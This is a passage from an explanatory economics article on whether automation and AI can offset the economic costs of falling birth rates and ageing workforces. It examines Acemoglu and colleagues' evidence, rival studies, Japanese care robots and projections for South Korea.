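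The most likely explanation is that these are imprecise estimates from different sets of countries and years. Another possibility is that labour fell by more than 16 log points. That figure counts adults, while the TFP calculation counts people with jobs. In the 38 countries with data, women's participation in paid work rose less where birth rates had been lower, by 11 percentage points for each birth fewer. If employment fell by 25 log points, a TFP gain of 15 log points would leave GDP unchanged. Smith objects to the paper calling GDP per working-age adult "GDP per worker", and the difference may matter a good deal here.

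The TFP result restates the original finding, so it is not separate evidence that automation was the cause. TFP measures the part of output that labour and capital do not explain, so it has to rise whenever GDP holds steady while the workforce shrinks and capital does not grow enough to make up the difference. Other changes, such as better government, would also raise TFP.

Capital could have been a more independent test, because the standard growth model predicts that it shrinks along with the workforce. Acemoglu and colleagues find that it rose, but they call the estimates noisy and draw weaker conclusions from them. They also looked for a productivity response in 60 American industries by comparing those located where births had been low with the rest. The estimate has the expected sign, but its standard error is larger than the estimate.

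### Signs of automation

Patents show more directly what inventors were working on. Acemoglu and colleagues examined three groups of American patents, including those that foreign firms filed in the United States. The first group is automation patents, which they identified by wording that resembled the task descriptions of an unusually large number of occupations. The second covers computing, control and information storage, and the third comes from industries that spend a large share of their income on labour. The table shows how many percentage points each group's share of new patents rose between 1990 and 2010 for one birth fewer per 100 people.

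| Type of patent | Countries | American local areas |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, control and information storage | 10 (4) | 14 (5) |
| Automation | 7 (9) | 7 (5) |
| Labour-intensive industries | 11 (7) | 7 (6) |

Every figure has the sign the theory predicts, but only the results for computing are clearly different from zero. Computing is also the least specific to automation of the three, since much software does not replace workers. Because these are shares of patents, they again show the direction of invention and not its amount.

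Countries with lower birth rates also exported relatively more high-tech goods. For American areas, the paper describes a shift of jobs from labour-intensive to research-intensive industries. The appendix table shows the opposite signs for both groups of industries, probably because the two column headings are swapped.

The researchers then tested three other ways in which fewer births could raise output per adult:

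- **Women's work.** Smaller families might free women to take jobs. But women's employment grew less where births had been lower, so this cannot explain the gain.
- **Schooling.** Parents and schools might spend more on each child. Across countries, years of schooling rose less where births had been lower. In American areas the share of young adults with a degree did rise, by about 2 percentage points. A degree raises pay by about 75 log points, so this explains 1.5 log points of a wage gain of more than 10.
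- **The move out of farming.** The estimates are small, imprecise and inconsistent between countries and American areas.

The results for women's work and schooling are surprising, since most people would expect fewer births to go with more of both. The likely reason is that the paper measures changes, and countries with many births in 1970 started from such low levels that they had the most room to improve. The results rule out the two rival explanations as the researchers define them, and they show how strongly catching up affects comparisons between countries at different stages of development.

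### American cities and where talented people move

Comparing places within the United States avoids many of these difficulties, because all 722 commuting zones share a currency, a legal system and a federal government. For these zones, Acemoglu and colleagues use weekly wages, which count only people with jobs, and hold the mix of ages, sexes, races and education levels constant. One fewer birth per 100 people in 1940 was associated with 15 log points (4) more wage growth between 1960 and 2020. With every adjustment, including those for the size of farming and manufacturing, the figure is 7 (2), which is still clearly above zero, unlike the estimate for countries.

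The effect is smaller across American commuting zones than across countries, mainly because local birth rates do not stay low for as long. Fifty years after a fall of one birth per 100 people, employment in a commuting zone is about 7% lower, while a country's working-age population is 16 log points lower. Automation therefore has less lost output to offset, about 4 log points instead of 9.6. Total earnings did not change detectably.

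Smith doubts that low birth rates caused the faster wage growth. Cities such as New York, Boston and San Francisco had few births in 1940 and fast wage growth after 1970, when knowledge industries were gathering there and talented people were moving in from places such as Gary, Indiana. He cites research by the economist Enrico Moretti linking this sorting to the widening gap between American regions. A measure of schooling from before 1970 would not capture the later migration, and a degree reflects only part of a person's skill. Smith finds it hard to believe that Silicon Valley owes part of its success to Bay Area families having few children around 1940, as the birth-rate explanation implies.

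His argument also involves geography. A firm can patent a robot in Boston and install it in Gary, and the areas most exposed to robots include Detroit, Lansing and Muncie, which are all inland.

The paper's appendix has some evidence on this. Acemoglu and colleagues repeated their estimates after adjusting for each area's starting mix of industries and letting the effect of that mix differ between periods. This removes the advantage a city had from starting with industries that were about to do well. The table gives the wage gain over 30 years, in log points, for one fewer birth.

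| Further adjustment | Without industry mix | With industry mix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 (1.9) | 7.1 (1.5) |
| All the others together | 7.8 (1.2) | 2.7 (1.2) |
| Each area's own trend | 8.9 (2.3) | 1.9 (1.7) |

The effect remains positive throughout but shrinks by two thirds or more in the strictest comparisons. This partly supports Smith. An area's industries in 1960 or 1990 explain much of the apparent effect of births, and people who moved later because of their talent could explain some of the rest.

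The paper also reports estimates that count small and large areas equally. The effect over 60 years is much smaller in these estimates, at 5 log points, or 3 with every adjustment. The figures printed for the 30-year periods are identical to the ordinary ones, so they can't be used to check those results.

### Soldiers and civilians

A lower birth rate makes a population both smaller and older. To separate the two effects, Acemoglu and colleagues compared military and civilian deaths in the Second World War. Military deaths were mostly of young men, so they reduced both the population and its share of young adults. Civilian deaths occurred at all ages and left the age structure much the same. If a shortage of young workers drives automation, military deaths should have raised later income per head, while civilian deaths should not have.

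The test relates each country's GDP per head in 1985 to its losses, adjusting only for GDP per head in 1935. It covers 31 countries, 18 of which have data on age. The table shows the change, in log points, for each 1% of the 1935 population that died.

| | Military deaths | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Population in 1955 (31 countries) | −2.2 (1.8) | −3.6 (1.1) |
| Share of young adults in 1955 (18 countries) | −2.8 (1.1) | −0.3 (0.6) |
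| GDP per head in 1985 (31 countries) | +9.1 (3.7) | −3.6 (2.7) |
| GDP per head in 1985 (18 countries) | +4.5 (2.5) | −4.6 (1.8) |

The estimates have the signs the theory predicts, and neither kind of death is related to growth before the war. But the estimated gain from military deaths is implausibly large. In the 18 countries, losing 1% of the population in the armed forces reduced the number of young adults by about 3.8 log points. If young workers earn 30% of GDP, the direct loss of GDP is 1.1 log points. Yet GDP per head rose by 4.5 log points and the population fell by about 1, so total GDP was about 3.5 log points higher. To explain this, automation would have had to raise GDP by about four times the direct loss.

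The dates do not fit well either. The gain becomes statistically significant only from 1985, when a soldier aged 25 in 1943 would have been 67. The shortage of young men in 1950 was long past by then, although some labour scarcity could have persisted because the children he might have had would have been at work.

Other consequences of the war probably explain part of the pattern. Germany and Japan lost millions of soldiers, then rebuilt with new institutions and grew very fast. Poland and Yugoslavia lost huge numbers of civilians, then spent the next four decades under communist governments. Adjusting for income in 1935 does not account for these differences. The comparison is consistent with the idea that young workers are the ones who matter, but it cannot establish this from 31 countries with such different post-war histories.

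### Studies that find the opposite

Several studies have found that ageing slows growth. Maestas, Mullen and Powell (2023) compared American states between 1980 and 2010. They used each state's earlier age structure to predict how fast it would age, so that migration would not distort the result. When the share of people aged 60 and over rose by 10%, GDP per head was about 5% lower. Smith mentions a 2018 study by Ozimek, DeAntonio and Zandi with a similar finding.

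Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced Maestas, Mullen and Powell's result exactly and then varied the method. The table shows the change in GDP per head over ten years, in log points, when the share of older people rises by 10 log points.

| Version | Change in GDP per head |
|---|---|
| Original | −5.5 (1.7) |
| Without adjusting for industry mix | −0.3 (2.5) |
| Without Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, DC | −3.5 (2.5) |
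| Without either | +0.9 (2.9) |

One objection is that the industry adjustments are excessive for a sample of 153 observations. That concern is fair, but a state that depended on steel in 1980 lost jobs and young people together, so without the adjustments ageing would appear to have slowed its growth. In a state with a different industry, ageing could appear to have sped growth up. Dropping three unusual places weakens the estimate, but its range still includes the original figure.

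They call the result for states fragile because it loses statistical significance when the adjustments change, but their own 50-year estimate for countries does too. Their better reply is the evidence from commuting zones, where predicted ageing is associated with faster wage growth whether or not they adjust for industry.

In *Demographic Structure and Macroeconomic Trends* (2019), Aksoy, Basso and colleagues followed OECD countries from 1970 to 2014. By Smith's account, they found that low fertility and slow population growth went with slower economic growth. Acemoglu and colleagues do not re-examine this study, and respond only that such work looks at shorter periods and does not use differences in birth rates. Their point about shorter periods has some force, since they find that the gains take decades to build up. That delay also means that a country could have decades of slower growth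 first.

Hayashi (2025) studied 52 countries that already had high life expectancy and low fertility by 1990. Between 1990 and 2020, a 10% higher ratio of people aged 50–79 to people aged 20–49 was associated with GDP per head growing about 0.35 percentage points a year more slowly. According to Smith, Hayashi finds that lower birth rates help countries whose fertility is above the replacement rate, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run, and harm those below it.

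The disagreement is about theory. Hayashi relates income growth to the level of the age ratio. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that growth, which is a change in income, should be related to the rise in the ratio, and when they do this, the negative effect disappears. Hayashi uses the level because he thinks younger workers do the research, so their number sets the speed of progress, and an old country would grow slowly for as long as it stayed old. The models of Romer and Jones have the same structure. If ageing instead changes the level of income once, growth should be related to the rise in the ratio. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that younger workers are more likely than older ones to do manual work that competes with machines, but that does not show who does the research.

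They also ran the comparison on Hayashi's group of countries. One fewer birth still went with 21 log points (10) more GDP per working-age adult over 25 years, or 18 (11) with all the adjustments. This sample has only 75 observations, but it is the one most like today's ageing countries, and the effect is as large as in the whole sample.

Two older studies give some support to the hopeful view. Li and Zhang (2007) used the fact that China's one-child policy applied only to the Han majority, and found that provinces with larger Han populations grew faster between 1978 and 1998. The comparison covers only 28 provinces, which also differed in many other ways. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2017 work, summarised in Equitable Growth's *Demographics, robots, and global economic growth*, found neither a negative relationship between ageing and growth across countries since 1990 nor a large gain. Bradshaw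 and McDermott's *No evidence ageing or declining populations compromise socio-economic performance of countries* (2025) reaches a similarly reassuring conclusion.

### Fertility of 0.75

In most of the countries that Acemoglu and colleagues compare, a low birth rate slowed the growth of the workforce but did not shrink it. The fall of 16 log points is relative to a country with more births. The estimates therefore come mainly from the difference between fast and slow workforce growth, whereas South Korea's workforce faces rapid decline. South Korea's birth rate, at 0.46 births per 100 people, is already too low to fall by another whole point.

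The economist Jesús Fernandez-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes, considers this a fatal problem for any forecast. He compares a fertility rate of 1.56 children per woman with one of 0.75, close to South Korea's.

| Children per woman | Each generation as a share of the last | Population change per year | Population left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | 76% | −0.9% | About 40% |
| 0.75 | 37% | −3.35% | About 3.5% |

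A statistical analysis would class both as low fertility, yet after a century one population is 11 times the size of the other. He places all the variation in the paper's data, even the births of 1980, in the gentle decline of the first row. In an interview in Works in Progress' *the economics of the baby bust*, he grants that low fertility also has good aspects, but he emphasises speed.

Such low rates may last. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick fitted trends for 236 countries and territories and found that 219 point downwards and none are levelling off. In a conclusion that Sawyer (2026) reproduces in *New Paper*, they expect fertility to stay near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe. They expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first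 time*. The UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion about thirty years later. Part of the difference is already visible, since 37 countries recently recorded 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected.

The past is a poor guide here because a faster decline in the workforce would require a much larger response. With a labour share of 0.6, a workforce that shrinks by 0.9% a year takes about 0.5 points a year off total GDP growth before capital or technology responds. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate a TFP gain of 15 log points over thirty years, also 0.5 points a year, which would roughly offset that loss. If the workforce shrinks by 3.35% a year, the direct loss is 2 points a year, four times as much. A response in proportion to the shortage would offset even that, but TFP would then have to grow about 3 points a year faster than otherwise, for decades.

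Some evidence suggests that the effect does not fade as birth rates fall. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated it separately for births in 1950, 1960, 1970 and 1980, and found that one fewer birth was associated with gains of 13, 26, 32 and 26 log points, respectively. The last figure covers only twenty years of growth. These results count against the benefit being limited to the baby-boom years, but few workforces had begun to shrink during the period studied.

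They accept much of the criticism. They write that changes as rapid as China's lie outside the historical evidence, that their evidence for the role of technology is indirect, and that the response may differ between periods. According to MIT, China's working-age population peaked at 1 billion and may be around 300 million by 2100. This fall of 120 log points would be nearly five times the 25-point fall that one fewer birth per 100 people produced over seventy years.

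## Can AI do the jobs that ageing leaves unfilled?

When the braceros left, growers quickly replaced them with machines in crops where suitable machines were already on sale, but production of most other crops fell. An ageing country faces the same problem in every industry at once. Industrial robots have spread through the factories of ageing countries, but much of the work that ageing leaves undone is in hospitals, care homes, offices and farms.

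### How researchers score exposure

To estimate how much of this work machines could do, researchers usually start with exposure, a score for how much of a job AI could do or help with. They divide each occupation into tasks or abilities, score AI on each one, and average the scores, giving more weight to whatever matters most in the job. An industry's exposure is the average exposure of its workers. Here is the calculation for two jobs, with invented numbers.

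| | AI's score (0–100) | Weight for a payroll clerk | Weight for a carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing documents | 90 | 80% | 15% |
| Talking with people | 50 | 15% | 35% |
| Lifting, washing and dressing people | 10 | 5% | 50% |
| **Exposure of the job** | | **80** | **36** |

A nursing home with nine carers for every clerk would score about 40.

*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025) uses scores of this kind for 16 industries. Finance, education and information score highest, and agriculture, transport and construction lowest. The scores describe American jobs, so applying them elsewhere assumes, for example, that a bank in Croatia divides up its work as an American bank does. *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) relaxes this assumption by using surveys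 of what individual workers do. A bookkeeper who works on paper can have a different score from one who uses spreadsheets.

A score of 36 does not mean that machines could replace 36 carers in every 100, because it leaves out what the machines cost, how well they do the job, whether the law allows them and whether residents would accept them. It also does not distinguish AI that would replace workers from AI that would make them more productive, and a shortage of workers encourages only the kind that replaces them.

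The OECD has published a measure of the gap between what AI can do and what each job requires. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD warns against reading the measure as a forecast of job losses. The gap is smallest for office and administrative support, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. It is larger for jobs that depend on judgement, social interaction or varied physical work.

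Some evidence links exposure to AI with actual growth. Gambacorta and colleagues compared industry growth in 56 economies between 2022 and 2023, using an index of each country's readiness for AI, based on its digital networks, skills, innovation and regulation. In better-prepared countries, highly exposed industries grew faster relative to the least exposed ones. The gap was about two percentage points wider for each additional standard deviation of preparedness. But the comparison covers a single year, when few firms had used generative AI for long, and banks and software firms in well-run countries could have grown faster for other reasons.

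### Which industries are ageing

Rees (2026), in *Old workers, young machines*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, concludes that AI and robots could offset the economic effects of an ageing workforce, but that this depends on which industries are ageing. Machines can most easily replace people in industries with young workforces, such as finance. Replacing people is harder in industries that have older workforces and many employees, such as agriculture and health.

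After two centuries of threshing machines and harvesters, the farm jobs that remain are often the ones engineers have not managed to mechanise cheaply. Farms now employ few people in most rich countries, so health and care matter more there.

An invented economy with two industries shows what such a mismatch does.

| | Finance | Care | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers today | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Workers lost to ageing over ten years | 10 | 60 | 70 |
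| Workers whose jobs machines could do | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Vacancies that machines fill | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Vacancies left open | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Workers no longer needed | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Across the whole economy, machines could do the work of 55 of the 70 missing people. But if they only replace missing workers within the same industry, they fill just 25 of the vacancies. Another 30 can be filled only if the 30 people finance no longer needs, or others in their place, go to work in care.

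Few bank clerks in their fifties will retrain as carers. *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* (2025) reports that older workers recover less well from losing a job and move less between occupations and industries. A country can shift labour from banking to care more easily if banks recruit fewer young people and care homes recruit more. Care homes would then have to offer pay and conditions that young people who would otherwise work in banks will accept. In Japan in 2017, care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, only 7% above the average minimum wage.

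If the move fails, a country can have unemployed office workers and unfilled care jobs at the same time. In November 2026, economists raised a similar worry with Kevin Warsh of the US Federal Reserve, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). They warned of a "China shock" for white-collar workers, a reference to the American factory towns that lost jobs to Chinese imports after 2000 and took many years to recover.

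### Which workers are exposed

Exposure to AI also varies with workers' age. In the OECD paper *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, André and Schief (2026) calculate exposure from the OECD's survey of adult skills, which asks people what they do at work. They separate automation, where AI does the task, from augmentation, where it helps the worker. Exposure to the two combined is highest in the middle of working life. Exposure to automation alone is highest among young workers and falls quickly with age, because experience tends to complement AI.

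The peak in middle age is smaller when André and Schief compare people with the same education and occupation in the same country, so part of it comes from the jobs middle-aged people hold. The unadjusted pattern is still the useful one for an ageing country, because it is based on the jobs people of each age do.

This finding supports the hopeful view. Ageing makes young workers scarce, and if AI can do more of their tasks than of anyone else's, it can help where the shortage arises. The finding also matches the assumption of Acemoglu and colleagues that machines compete with younger workers and make older ones more valuable. The Pension Research Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers* adds that jobs that AI complements often offer flexible hours and remote work, which may persuade people to retire later. AI would then reduce the shortage by keeping people in work.

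André and Schief measure something different from Rees, so both can be right. An accountancy firm that cannot find trainees may be able to use AI for their work. When a 62-year-old nurse leaves a hospital, it needs another nurse. Automating trainee accountants' work does little to help the hospital unless more people then train as nurses instead of accountants.

People also learn to do senior work by doing junior work. A firm that gives its trainees' tasks to AI saves money now, but in fifteen years it may have nobody to replace its experienced staff. The German firms that ran short of trainees had a related problem and invested less. André and Schief also warn that AI will require people to retrain and change jobs, and new firms to replace old ones, and that these changes may all happen less in an older society.

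### Software and machines in late 2026

Progress has been much faster in software than in machines that handle people and objects. As of late 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. In principle, they can also do a good deal of other work that people do entirely at a computer. But few firms have reorganised around them. Central Banking's article describes the use of AI as "wide but shallow" and reports that the pace of adoption depends on firms rather than on the technology.

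Machines for physical care are at an earlier stage. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, lists devices that lift people, bathe them, record their vital signs and help them to feed themselves. Care robots are now fairly common in Japan, but elsewhere most care providers have only experimented with them. Few studies have found that they consistently reduce staff workload. They also create work, because someone has to fix them and help residents to use them.

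Each of these devices does one task, whereas a carer on a single visit may wash, dress, lift and calm a resident. If a robot does only the lifting, a carer still has to be there to do the rest. Southern planters had the same problem with tractors while workers still picked cotton by hand. The most common care robots avoid this problem. They are sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed or falls, so staff can skip whole visits to check on residents who are asleep. In a Japanese government survey, 32% of workers who had used these sensors said that they made fewer visits to residents' rooms.

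### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Care is the hardest case for the view that AI can fill the jobs ageing leaves open, because ageing raises demand for care while reducing the supply of carers. In Japan, 29.3% of people were 65 or over in 2024, and officials estimate a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040. The work is physically hard, and about one in seven care workers who quit gives back pain as a reason.

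Eggleston and colleagues studied 857 Japanese nursing homes in 2017, when 26% of them had at least one robot. A home may buy robots because it cannot recruit, so comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading. The researchers instead used differences in subsidies between prefectures, Japan's regional governments. Some prefectures planned to subsidise many robots per home and others none, and the subsidy was typically half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). Prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets. A home in a prefecture with the average plan was about nine percentage points more likely to have a robot than one in a prefecture with no plan.

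The table shows how many more staff a home had if it used robots, in log points, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Simple comparison | Using subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 4 (3) | 28 (7) |
| Nurses | 7 (3) | 39 (13) |
| All staff | 6 (4) | 26 (11) |
| Care workers on regular contracts | 3 (4) | −8 (12) |
| Care workers on flexible contracts | 8 (6) | 106 (17) |

Homes with robots had more staff, and all of the extra staff were on flexible contracts, which often mean part-time work and fewer benefits. These homes were also 26 percentage points less likely to report problems keeping staff.

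The size of the effect is hard to believe. The average home had 42 care workers, so 28 log points means about 13 more. Japanese nursing homes charge fixed prices and are nearly full, and the study finds no effect of robots on revenue growth, so a home could hardly have paid 13 extra carers out of the same income. Eggleston and colleagues have no data on hours, and they suggest that homes may have replaced full-time employees with larger numbers of part-time ones. In that case the total amount of care work may not have changed.

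An earlier summary by Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), in *Robots and labour in the service sector*, reports a modest fall in nurses' monthly wages and a smaller one for care workers, whose pay was already close to the legal minimum. Nurses may have done fewer night rounds, or more of them may have gone part-time, so their hourly pay may not have fallen.

A later study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), gives more believable numbers because it followed homes over time, surveying them in 2020 and 2022. Doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7, was associated with about 3% more caregivers, or 1.2 people per home, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute. Staff also left less often, and as robots took over some tasks, caregivers spent more of their effort on those that need a human touch.

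Care also seems to have improved. Homes that added robots restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of bed sores. But robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail residents tried to do more. These are all associations, and the robots may not be the cause. For example, better-managed homes may both buy robots and give better care.

The two studies suggest that care robots help homes to keep their staff and perhaps to look after residents better. Neither shows that a home with robots needs fewer staff. A robot that makes carers more productive or their jobs more bearable may be what Acemoglu calls labour-complementary, in which case a shortage of carers would weaken the incentive to develop it.

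Keeping staff longer could still reduce the shortage. In the 2017 data, homes with robots lost 14.3% of their care workers a year, and homes without robots lost 15.6%. If the same number of people entered the job each year, and those who left never returned to care, the lower rate would eventually give Japan 9% more care workers than the higher one. But the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance, and many workers who leave one home go to work in another.

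Japanese rules require one carer or nurse for every three residents, but the custodial homes in the 2017 survey had one for every 1.2, so the legal minimum is not what keeps staff numbers high. At that ratio, 100 more residents need 83 more staff. If robots let homes operate safely with one for every two residents, those 100 would need only 50. No study of these homes has found a reduction of that kind.

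### Why slow-growing services hold back the economy

When productivity rises in most of the economy but not in care, care becomes more expensive. Suppose a factory worker and a carer both earn 100 a day. Over a few decades, new machines double the factory worker's output and pay. The carer still looks after the same number of people, but the care home has to roughly double her pay too, or she will leave for the factory. A day of care now costs about twice as much, while the factory's products cost the same. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

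For most products a doubling of the price would reduce sales. But frail people cannot do without care, and ageing increases their number, so care takes up a growing share of spending. Growth in output per worker across the economy is roughly

g = (1 − s) × g(rest) + s × g(care)

- s is the share of care and similar services in GDP.
- g(care) is productivity growth in those services.
- g(rest) is productivity growth everywhere else.

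The table assumes that g(care) is zero.

| Share of slow-growing services in GDP | Growth if the rest grows 1.5% a year | Growth if the rest grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 1.05% | 2.1% |

If the share of spending on services with slow productivity growth rises from 10% to 20%, the economy loses 0.15 percentage points of growth a year in the slower case and 0.3 in the faster one. The EU and Japan need about 0.3 points a year to offset the effect of ageing on GDP per head, so this loss could double the extra growth they need. The faster AI improves office work, the more each further shift of spending towards these slow services reduces growth, although growth is still much higher than it would be without AI.

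Long-term care alone is too small to slow growth much. The EU expects public spending on it to rise by 0.8% of GDP by 2070, which would take only about 0.01 percentage points a year off growth in the slower case. The drag becomes serious only if hospitals and other hands-on services also grow as a share of the economy and fail to become more productive. Hospitals have more room to improve than long-term care, because much of their work is keeping records, scheduling appointments and reading scans. This may be why Gambacorta and colleagues count health care among the industries that adopt AI early, even though Rees finds little scope there to replace people.

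Measurement may also explain some of the slowness. If statisticians measure a care home's output in days of care, a home that reduces bed sores with the same staff is no more productive in the statistics.

AI could weaken the cost disease by lowering pay in other jobs. Care homes have to match pay elsewhere only because their staff could leave for better jobs. If clerks and call-centre staff earned less, care homes could recruit more easily without raising pay. That would fill care jobs but lower low-paid workers' living standards.

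### Do firms short of staff adopt AI faster?

If the hopeful view is right, employers who cannot fill vacancies should also take up AI sooner than those who can. The nursing homes offer a partial test, though of robots in 2017 and not of current AI. Homes with robots were no more likely than others to report trouble keeping staff (31% against 33%), but the robots may already have eased the problem by the time of the survey. More of the homes with robots were trying to improve pay to retain staff (59% against 45%), and more planned to hire foreign workers (41% against 30%). They were also larger and more likely to have a personnel manager. A shortage may have led these homes to adopt robots, or well-run homes may be more likely both to adopt robots and to work at finding and keeping staff.

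Most industry-level evidence is about how technology affects labour shortages, rather than the reverse. In *How do structural trends affect labour shortages and mismatch?*, Dorville, Filippucci and Marcolin studied 34 sectors in 26 OECD countries and found that AI that replaces workers reduced labour shortages. Ageing made shortages worse, but only over time, and so did the spread of digital technology in general. The finding on AI supports the claim that it can stand in for missing workers, but does not show that shortages led employers to adopt it.

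A shortage of staff could even slow adoption. In an OECD survey reported in Pearson's (2025) slides, *Reaping and Sharing the Benefits of AI in the Workforce*, 55% of employers named high costs as a barrier to using AI and 42% named a lack of skills. The survey probably predates most current AI tools. An accountancy firm with three unfilled posts has more to gain from AI than a fully staffed one, but fewer people free to set it up, check its work and train their colleagues. Cheaper and more capable AI lowers the cost barrier, but firms still need people to reorganise the work around it.

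Dorville and colleagues look at sectors instead of firms, and the nursing-home survey collected its staffing data after the robots had arrived, so neither can show whether shortages speed up the adoption of AI. A convincing test would record firms' vacancies before they adopted AI and use shortages with an outside cause, such as a change in visa rules.

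## Projections of how much automation could offset

Economists can estimate how much AI would have to add to output to cover the cost of ageing without knowing whether a shortage of workers speeds up its adoption. They start from a forecast of the population by age, then assume a productivity gain from AI and a response from firms' capital and people's willingness to work. In the simplest version, AI raises total factor productivity (TFP), and output grows by that gain plus the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income. The size of the workforce is fairly predictable, so projections differ mainly in their assumptions about AI's productivity gain and the response of capital.

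Most of these projections assume a size for the gain from AI, either basing it on studies of which tasks AI can do or trying several values. They can therefore test whether a gain of a given size would be enough to offset the cost of ageing, but not whether a shortage of workers would produce that gain.

Two prominent projections leave out any boost from AI. The OECD forecasts slower growth in GDP per head, assuming that productivity keeps growing at its recent pace. Gruss, Huang and colleagues (2025), in a chapter of the *World Economic Outlook* from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), explicitly exclude any effect of ageing on automation and AI. In their model, which covers 69 economies with about two thirds of the world's output, growth is 1.1 percentage points a year lower in 2025–50 than in 2016–18. Population change accounts for almost three quarters of the drop, or about 0.8 points,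 which is the loss that AI would have to offset.

### South Korea to 2050

*Transforming the Future* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by economists at the Bank of Korea and the IMF, compares the loss from ageing with the gain from AI in South Korea. It estimates that ageing alone would lower the country's output by 16.5% between 2023 and 2050. This estimate uses the UN's population projections and a labour share of 0.517, and assumes that people of each age and sex will be as likely to work as today. The loss is equivalent to 0.67 percentage points of growth a year, the figure given in *South Korea's Rapid Aging Doesn't Have to Be Economic Destiny* (2025), a Global Issues article by four IMF economists.

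To estimate the gain from AI, Chang and colleagues sorted Korean jobs by how much of the work AI could do. About half the workforce is in highly exposed jobs. These are split almost evenly between jobs where AI would mostly help the worker, such as the professions, and jobs where it could replace the worker, such as clerical work. They put these shares into a model in which AI takes over some tasks from people. In some scenarios, AI also helps people with the tasks they keep, makes all work more productive, or does both.

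| Scenario | Gain in TFP | Gain in output | Gain in growth (points a year) | Output in 2050 after ageing and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | −16.5% |
| AI replaces some workers and makes all work more productive | 2.1% | 4.2% | 0.15 | −13.0% |
| AI replaces some workers and helps others | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.30 | −9.5% |
| AI does all three | 3.2% | 12.6% | 0.44 | −6.0% |

In the best case for South Korea, ageing lowers annual GDP growth by 0.67 percentage points and AI raises it by 0.44, a net loss of 0.23 points a year. Output in 2050 is then about 6% lower than it would be with neither ageing nor AI. Asia Business Daily's *AI Adoption, Which Jobs Become 'Winners'?* gives a figure of 5.9%. AI offsets two thirds of the loss in total GDP in this case and less than a quarter in the weakest one. The economy could still grow, because ordinary technical progress and investment would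 also add to output.

The result depends heavily on whether capital shrinks along with the workforce. With a labour share of 0.517, output falls by 16.5% if the amount of labour falls by about 30% and capital does not shrink at all. A 30% fall is plausible, since the IMF expects South Korea to lose that share of its working-age population by 2050. But if capital stayed constant, each remaining worker would have about 40% more equipment. If firms let their capital shrink in proportion to the workforce, as the standard growth model predicts, ageing would cut output by about 30%, or 1.3 points a year, and the best AI scenario would offset only a third of the loss.

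The AI gain also depends on investment. In the best scenario, output rises by 12.6% but TFP by only 3.2%, so most of the increase has to come from extra capital, roughly a fifth more than Korea would otherwise have. Korean firms would have to keep investing as though their workforce were not shrinking, and then invest more on top of that. Acemoglu and colleagues would expect something like this because automation raises the return on capital, but the four IMF economists expect ageing to reduce investment.

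Capital matters just as much for GDP per head. South Korea needs output per working-age adult to grow about 1.2 percentage points a year faster up to 2048. If its capital stock holds steady, the extra equipment per worker adds about 0.6 points and AI adds 0.44, which together come close to what is needed. If capital shrinks with the workforce, only AI's 0.44 points remain.

Using Korean company records up to 2022, Chang and colleagues found that firms using AI were more profitable than similar firms that didn't, but not clearly more productive overall. Only large, established firms showed a productivity gain. These records are a weak guide to the next 25 years, because only 4.3% of firms used AI in 2022 and their tools came before today's chatbots and agents.

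### How large the gain from AI might be

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. Chang and colleagues list three from 2023 and 2024, all for the United States over ten years. Acemoglu expected total factor productivity to rise by 0.53–0.66% over the whole period, Cazzaniga and colleagues at the IMF expected 1.3–3.9%, and Briggs and Kodnani at Goldman Sachs expected 9.2%.

Acemoglu's forecast is useful as history because its arithmetic is simple. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would take over or speed up within ten years, about 4.6%, by the average saving on the cost of that work, about 14%, to get an overall saving of 0.66%. He then lowered this to 0.53%, arguing that AI had started with the tasks that are easiest to learn.

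The 4.6% now looks much too low as a measure of what AI can do. It was based on the systems of 2023, which could do far less than today's AI agents, and on an early guess at how many uses would pay for themselves. His caution about the pace of adoption has held up better, since firms' use of AI is still "wide but shallow". Anyone using the same formula today would need to assume a larger share of work, and would still have to guess how quickly firms reorganise.

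The IMF's estimates have risen. At the October 2026 launch of an IMF book on Asia, Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, said that AI would add between 0.5 and 1 percentage points to growth in advanced Asian economies, and that countries which captured this gain would "more than offset the demographic pressure" (AsiaOne, *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem*, 2026). According to the book, China, Japan and South Korea could lose nearly 25% of their workers by 2050.

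A rough calculation supports her claim for part of the range. Losing a quarter of the workforce over 24 years is a decline of 1.2% a year. With a labour share of 0.6 and constant capital, that lowers annual growth by 0.7 percentage points, which is in the middle of the range for AI. If capital shrinks at the same rate, growth falls by 1.2 points, more than the top of the range.

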